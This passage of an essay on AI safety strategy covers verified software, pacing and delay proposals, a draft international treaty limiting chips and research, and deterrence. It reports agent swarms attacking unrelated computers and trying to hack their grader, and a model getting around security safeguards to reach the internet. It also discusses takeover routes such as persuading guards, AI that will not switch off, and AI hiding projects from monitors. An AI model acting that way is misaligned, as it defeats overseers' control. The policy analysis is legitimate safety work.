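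The proofs of 2026 advance one part of this plan, since AI can now write very long proofs that people couldn't. But the models of systems that these proofs rely on are still narrow. Anthropic and Theorem's model describes a processor and a single-threaded Linux program, both of which people designed to follow exact rules. A power grid is harder to describe, though engineers understand its physics well. No comparable rules exist for how voters, soldiers or cells behave.

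The objections to verified software are stronger here. If researchers can fail to notice that an AI has modelled the wrong data-storage system, they could easily miss an error in a model of a city. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system has been "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean so many different things. A specification such as "don't harm anyone" is also far harder to write than "don't crash". If people leave the AI to write it, the guarantee depends on an AI they don't trust.

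*Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes modelling the adversary's capabilities as well as the potential harm and the surrounding system that makes the harm possible. This is good engineering practice, but a superintelligence may have capabilities that the model leaves out. For example, even if someone proved that no software attack could open a data centre's door, a superintelligence could still persuade a guard to open it.

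Proofs are therefore most promising for controllers and other equipment whose behaviour engineers can describe exactly. Protecting power and water systems this way would be well worth doing even if a model of human flourishing turns out to be impossible.

### If every program were secure

Even if this work removed every exploitable flaw from the world's software, a misaligned AI could still persuade or bribe people who have legitimate access. It could look for hardware faults, where a chip behaves differently from the model used in the proofs. It could also order materials and equipment from suppliers who didn't know what they were for.

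How much it helps to close one route to a takeover depends on how capable the AI is. Suppose an AI could take over through software, persuasion, hardware or physical supply, and that its chances of success on each route are independent. If a moderately capable AI has a 40% chance through software and a 2% chance through each of the others, securing all software cuts its total chance from 44% to 6%. For a superintelligence with a 50% chance on every route, the total falls only from 94% to 88%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why hardening software could protect very well against the first dangerous systems but poorly against much stronger ones.

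People could oversee most of the work, because it divides into small tasks like those models already do, and people can check much of it without trusting the AI. They can also withdraw a bad patch if they notice it in time. Secure software would be a large part of Critch's "AI immune system", and unlike the part that destroys equipment, it doesn't require attacking anyone.

Securing software and infrastructure still fails the card-deck test for a pivotal act. Hardening one's own software doesn't change what the next developer builds or how likely that system is to be misaligned. A careless company can train a dangerous AI in its own data centre without breaking into anyone else's.

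## Buying time through demonstrations, slower training and agreements

To stop a careless company from training a dangerous AI, somebody has to persuade or force it to wait. People can do most of this without a dangerous AI, and some of it without any AI, so oversight is easy. It is harder to get every developer to wait at the same time, and for long enough to matter.

### Showing people the danger

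Christiano doesn't describe a convincing demonstration of the risk in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, but one could be modest. Researchers could copy a company's network, give a supervised model an ordinary task inside the copy, and record it breaking into a machine it had no permission to touch. Officials could then send their own experts to repeat the run and read the logs. The experts would have a good chance of finding out if the model or the researchers had faked something. The model would need no abilities beyond those of models already on sale.

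An unplanned demonstration came in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, which no one had asked them to do. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded them, and some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. But Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that two things convinced him companies must slow down. One was this incident, which involved Hugging Face. The other was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

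Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

A scare can change what companies do, at least when their leaders were already worried. Amodei, for example, has worked on AI risk since 2016. Ministers, voters and less careful developers are harder to persuade. Christiano expects no strong consensus about catastrophic AI until such systems already pose a meaningful risk each year, and he thinks the world might react unproductively even if it did agree.

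Demonstrating that an AI is dangerous also shows that it is powerful, so a general who watches one break into a network may want one too. The most useful demonstration for buying time is probably of an AI doing something its owners told it not to do, since that gives even an ambitious government a reason to hesitate.

### A superintelligence that switches itself off

*What an aligned ASI that is about to foom should do*, a forum post from 2025, proposes that a superintelligence carry out the demonstration. ("Foom" is slang for an AI rapidly improving itself to superintelligence.) The post comes from someone at the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such dangers. It argues against burning GPUs because people would build new ones, and the AI would have to suppress humanity forever to stop them.

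The post's alternative is a "gentle foom", in which an aligned superintelligence demonstrates its capabilities without harming anyone and tries hard not to break any laws. It explains that the next such system might kill everyone and that regulation could prevent this. Then it restores things to how they were and switches itself off, leaving humanity to decide what to do.

Having an AI show that it could overpower everyone and then switch itself off is politically about as mild as a pivotal act could be. It destroys nothing and leaves governments in charge, but it requires an AI that really could overpower everyone. If its makers have misjudged its goals, the AI will gain that power and then not switch off. Willingness to switch off is also one of the harder things to train into an AI, since staying on helps with almost any goal. In a reply under the post, a commenter accepts that somebody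 would first have to know how to align a superintelligence at least well enough to make it switch off.

People might not choose very freely afterwards, either, because a superintelligence would presumably be the most persuasive speaker in history, and they couldn't easily tell a sound argument from manipulation. After it was shut down, its developer would still have the files needed to run it again, and every rival would know that superintelligence was possible. If governments responded by racing to build their own, the demonstration would have made things worse. A recorded laboratory break-in would shock people less, but it would carry almost none of these risks.

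### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei wants developers to slow down without stopping. He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say convincingly how they would use the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so working on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment.

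His September plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each AI company with roughly the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would let others check that the company was keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

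According to a passage that StanislavKrym reposted, Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the stage in which it learns to predict text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic is using the time mainly to better protect its models against theft and improve the next one's alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He is trying to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor and no person intervenes or understands what is happening. He compares the wait to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".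 Yudkowsky similarly compared a pivotal AGI to a nuclear core, but he was worried about the core's design as well as its speed.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a computer model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate how much different policies would delay various milestones. Lifland (2026) gives the group's results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the model themselves in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

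| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

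The six-week delay gains only two or three days because it stops a training run but not the research. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing ideas with the models they have, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they learn. Two or three days is 5% to 7% of 42 days, so the delay has about the same effect as slowing research by 6% for six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

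Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the American companies are so close together. A company that releases its product six weeks late may lose much of its lead, even though the delay hardly changes when somebody builds something dangerous.

A waiting period does better because it slows the research itself. As a simple illustration, suppose that research speed doubles every *T* days when each new model goes straight to work on its successor. If every model has to wait *w* days, research always runs at the speed that the AI of *w* days ago allows. The doubling time then lengthens to *T*′, where

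*T*′ = *T* × 2^(*w*/*T*′).

If *T* is 90 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the doubling time to about 99 days, and a 60-day wait to about 125. Over four doublings, the waits add 37 days and 142 days. These inputs are invented, but the results are close to those of the much more detailed model, and they show why the total delay to superintelligence can be longer than a single wait but still not very long. Gould and Bostock explain that during a wait, researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

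Even 126 days is only about a third of the shortest slowdown Amodei hoped for in September. In the simple race model described earlier, adding 126 days to the available time would still leave slightly less than the year people need for their share of the alignment work. Lifland's estimates also generously assume that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's 14 days are an experiment at one company.

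The mathematician Olle Häggström is more critical of the offer. In September he compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and he compared Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50 when the driver ought to stop. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says he should have written 85 instead of 50. He assumes that self-improvement might take six more generations of Claude to reach the critical level. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 12 weeks, but only if research stopped completely during each wait.

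### Why one company won't stop alone

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably reveal it if the company were pretending. That may be true, but evaluators with access to the training schedule could settle the question without anyone risking their job.

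A third commenter explained why Anthropic doesn't stop. Suppose its leaders think there is an 80% chance of things going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 60%. The reasoning is sound for a single developer, but every developer can consider itself the careful one and make the same calculation, and then nobody stops. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90%, they should all prefer it to racing, but no developer can bring it about alone.

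Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. He writes that people can make the risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

Lifland disagrees with it outright. He doesn't think anyone is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help, so making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed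 and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

### A limit on how well models predict

OpenAI's leaders have also begun to propose limits. On the day of Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested restricting how far AI's intelligence should surpass people's. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that others could measure, based on a quantity called perplexity. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the *n* words (strictly, tokens) that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is

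(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a chance of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Models with lower perplexity are generally more capable. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI's behaviour to an agreed standard.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick immediately, but there are probably subtler ones, and to find them auditors would need to read the company's training methods and data.

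Two other problems would remain even if nobody cheated. Companies could keep improving their existing models in later stages of training, perhaps until they were better at AI research than any person. Researchers would also keep discovering more efficient methods that they weren't yet allowed to use. A company that broke the agreement could then apply several months of discoveries at once, and so could anyone who stole them. Larsen and colleagues observe that almost every proposal for slowing AI has some form of this problem. They still favour the limit because it would establish a standard that people could improve, but they would like it much better if it also restricted the research.

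### A treaty that limits chips and research

The most detailed plan of that kind is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people keep using the AI they have. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. So they want a coalition led by the United States and China that eventually covers the whole world.

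The treaty measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. It bans new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, while smaller runs are unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would ban training it again. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because no one knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be fatal.

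Enforcing this is practical because the specialised chips are expensive and frontier training needs thousands of them. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips using supply records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Governments would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Anyone whose chips together had more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would check whether the monitored chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones.

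Under the 16-chip limit, a small group could secretly skip the approval process but would struggle to break the ban. If each chip manages about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, 16 chips would pass the approval threshold of 10²² operations in about a week but take about two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴.

That protection would weaken if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three every year. At that rate, the computing needed would fall 81-fold in four years, and 16 chips could do in nine days what had taken them two years. A single discovery could also produce a large drop. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 7.

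The treaty also bans some research, a step its designers say they dislike but consider necessary. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview these researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt. If a country refused to take part, the coalition would start with export controls and sanctions, and might eventually disrupt its project by other means.

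### Does a halt only delay?

In March 2023, nine months after *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine that AI laboratories should "shut it all down". This is consistent with his earlier claim that joint restraint only delays the danger, because he made an exception for a complete worldwide halt. The treaty attempts something close to such a halt. It allows chip production but controls how people use the chips, and it restricts research that would let them do the same work with fewer.

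He also wrote in 2022 that having to get alignment right on the first critical try would threaten humanity even with unlimited time. In his view, then, a halt isn't enough by itself, and someone has to use it to learn how to align a superintelligence. The treaty's designers suggest lifting the restrictions only once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving such problems and experts agree that their methods work. A halt passes the card-deck test while it holds, because the next developer isn't allowed to build anything dangerous. It also doesn't require an AI that people would have to oversee.

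Because the chips would still exist, a country that left the treaty could begin training quickly, before others had time to respond. If everyone dismantled the chips and the factories, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues decided against that to preserve the benefits of existing AI and make the treaty easier to accept. Critics also worry about governments that track researchers and control computing. Supporters reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be far worse for freedom.

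Scher and colleagues also address Carlsmith's hope that a shorter pause would be enough if AI did most of the alignment research. They call relying on this "an irresponsible gamble", since early AGIs might be unable to solve the problem quickly and might not be trustworthy enough to try. But a halt could still allow some AI help with alignment research, because people would keep the models they already had. By late 2026 those models were good at repairing known faults, so a halt now would leave alignment researchers with much better assistants than a halt in 2025 would have.

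But waiting has made the treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues say governments have to stop before anyone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI development. After that, inspectors would have to control how people run such models as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. If Amodei is right that AI has been the main cause of faster progress since the summer, that point may be close.

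### Deterrence by sabotage

States that don't trust each other enough for a treaty might still deter each other with threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Because every state would expect this, none would try. States can make such threats without a superintelligence and without any laboratory overpowering the world.

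The nuclear comparison is weak because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation comes after it, whereas a government that wants to stop a superintelligence has to act beforehand, on its best guess about what is happening inside someone else's data centre. Jason Ross Arnold raises this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Deterrence fails if the government sees the danger too late, and a false alarm over an ordinary training run may lead it to start a war. Rendall and colleagues' doubt about whether cyberattacks would destroy a rival's programme applies here too. Sabotage also leaves the researchers and their knowledge in place, so the saboteur may have to repeat it.

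The MIRI treaty includes a similar threat as a last resort, but its members would have agreed in advance on what was forbidden and would have inspectors to tell them whether it was happening. Deterrence is probably more useful for supporting an agreement than for replacing one.

### Pressure from inside the project

All these plans assume that there will be time once competitors have stopped. Thomas Cederborg disputes this in *Shutting down all competing AI projects* (2024), which describes a project that hurries even though it has no rivals left.

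His example resembles the fifty uploaded researchers on Arbital, but every assumption is more favorable. A group of people repeatedly enhance their own intelligence, trying each new method on a quarter of the group in case it has side effects. They build a limited AI that uploads them, gives them unlimited time, keeps them calm and sane, and permanently removes any threat from competing projects. They can vote by majority to launch a final, sovereign AI that will shape the future, or to take away the vote of any member whose enhancement has gone wrong.

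Then the newest and cleverest members notice that their enhancement has changed their values. If the others find out, they will lose their votes and any say over what the sovereign AI protects. Their best chance is to get it launched soon, using an older design that nobody has found fault with. They are very persuasive, and they even have an honest-sounding argument, which is that the next enhancement might produce a powerful mind with alien values. So the group rushes, even though it has no outside competitors.

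The danger is that the design has a flaw no one has noticed. Building an AI that pursues a given goal takes different skills from judging whether the goal is a good one. Cederborg compares this to the Moon landings, since engineers who can put a man on the Moon can't necessarily predict what the programme will do to society. He also cites a published proposal for what a superintelligence should aim at, which turned out to give extra influence to people who want to hurt others. This went unnoticed for years.

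Cederborg admits that most of the details in this story are unlikely, but the incentive is ordinary. In his second example, the whole population controls the limited AI, and launching the sovereign one requires a two-thirds vote in a referendum. If 70% support a particular design and their share is falling by one point a year, they have a little over three years before they lose the power to launch it. They may prefer a risky launch to none.

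Under a treaty, a president near the end of a term or a ruling party that expects to lose an election could reason the same way. Scher and colleagues similarly write that leaders may come to weigh the risk of a secret foreign project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. AI companies aren't united about their goals either. Lotz cites an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei has disputed the report and rejected that view.

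A commenter on Cederborg's post objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. Another pointed out that Arbital's definition only requires an act to make success much more likely, and the first commenter agreed. Cederborg changed his title anyway because the original had implied that launching the limited AI was good. He advises people to start examining possible goals now, because those who win more time may not get to use it. A treaty could reduce the pressure by requiring several independent governments to agree before anyone resumes, though each would have its own elections and factions.

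### What supervised AI could add

A treaty would produce an enormous amount of material to check, such as shipping records, electricity bills, satellite images and the code of every permitted training run. Supervised AI suits this work well because people can check its findings. If a model flags a warehouse for using too much power for its declared contents, inspectors can visit it. If a model finds a forbidden method in a company's code, an engineer can read those lines. Limits on perplexity would need the same kind of audit.

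As with audits of models, a report that finds no violations is much weaker evidence than one that finds some. If there are five secret data centres and an AI has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, it will find all five only 59% of the time, and one missed site could be enough to defeat the agreement. A misaligned AI might also conceal a project that served its goals. The United States and China should therefore each use their own models and compare the results. They would want to do this anyway, since neither would trust the other's models.

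AI could also help to build secure monitoring into chips. The treaty's designers want tamper-resistant mechanisms that reveal what a chip is computing, so that governments can allow more uses with fewer inspections. These mechanisms rely partly on software, and the machine-checked proofs of 2026 suggest that AI could prove some of that software's security properties. Someone would still have to find any chips that inspectors don't know about, because the proofs don't help with those.

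Governments may need evidence that AI agents break their rules before they need inspectors. Models can help by reading far more agent logs than people can and picking out cases where an agent broke its rules. Officials can then check these cases against the original records. The evaluators Amodei wants inside companies could use such a tool, and their findings would be more credible than a company's account of itself.

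### The politics in December 2026

Governments have taken some small steps. Amodei notes that the White House has issued an accord on superintelligence that supports evaluators inside AI companies, and has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline doesn't limit training, but it is the kind of transparency and confidence-building measure that Scher and colleagues propose to begin with.

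The balance of power in Washington is about to shift, and Lotz reports growing calls for restrictions on AI. States have made most of the rules so far, and politicians are arguing over whether a federal law should override them. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz supports him on both points, though they disagree about much else.

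There is much less support for a halt. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their treaty didn't exist. As of 2026, one of the industry's most prominent advocates of slowing down still opposes stopping. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, made a more modest request to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he asked for the technical, legal and institutional ability to restrict frontier AI if governments ever decide to do so. Much of the work of building that ability is locating the chips, which becomes harder as companies install more of them.
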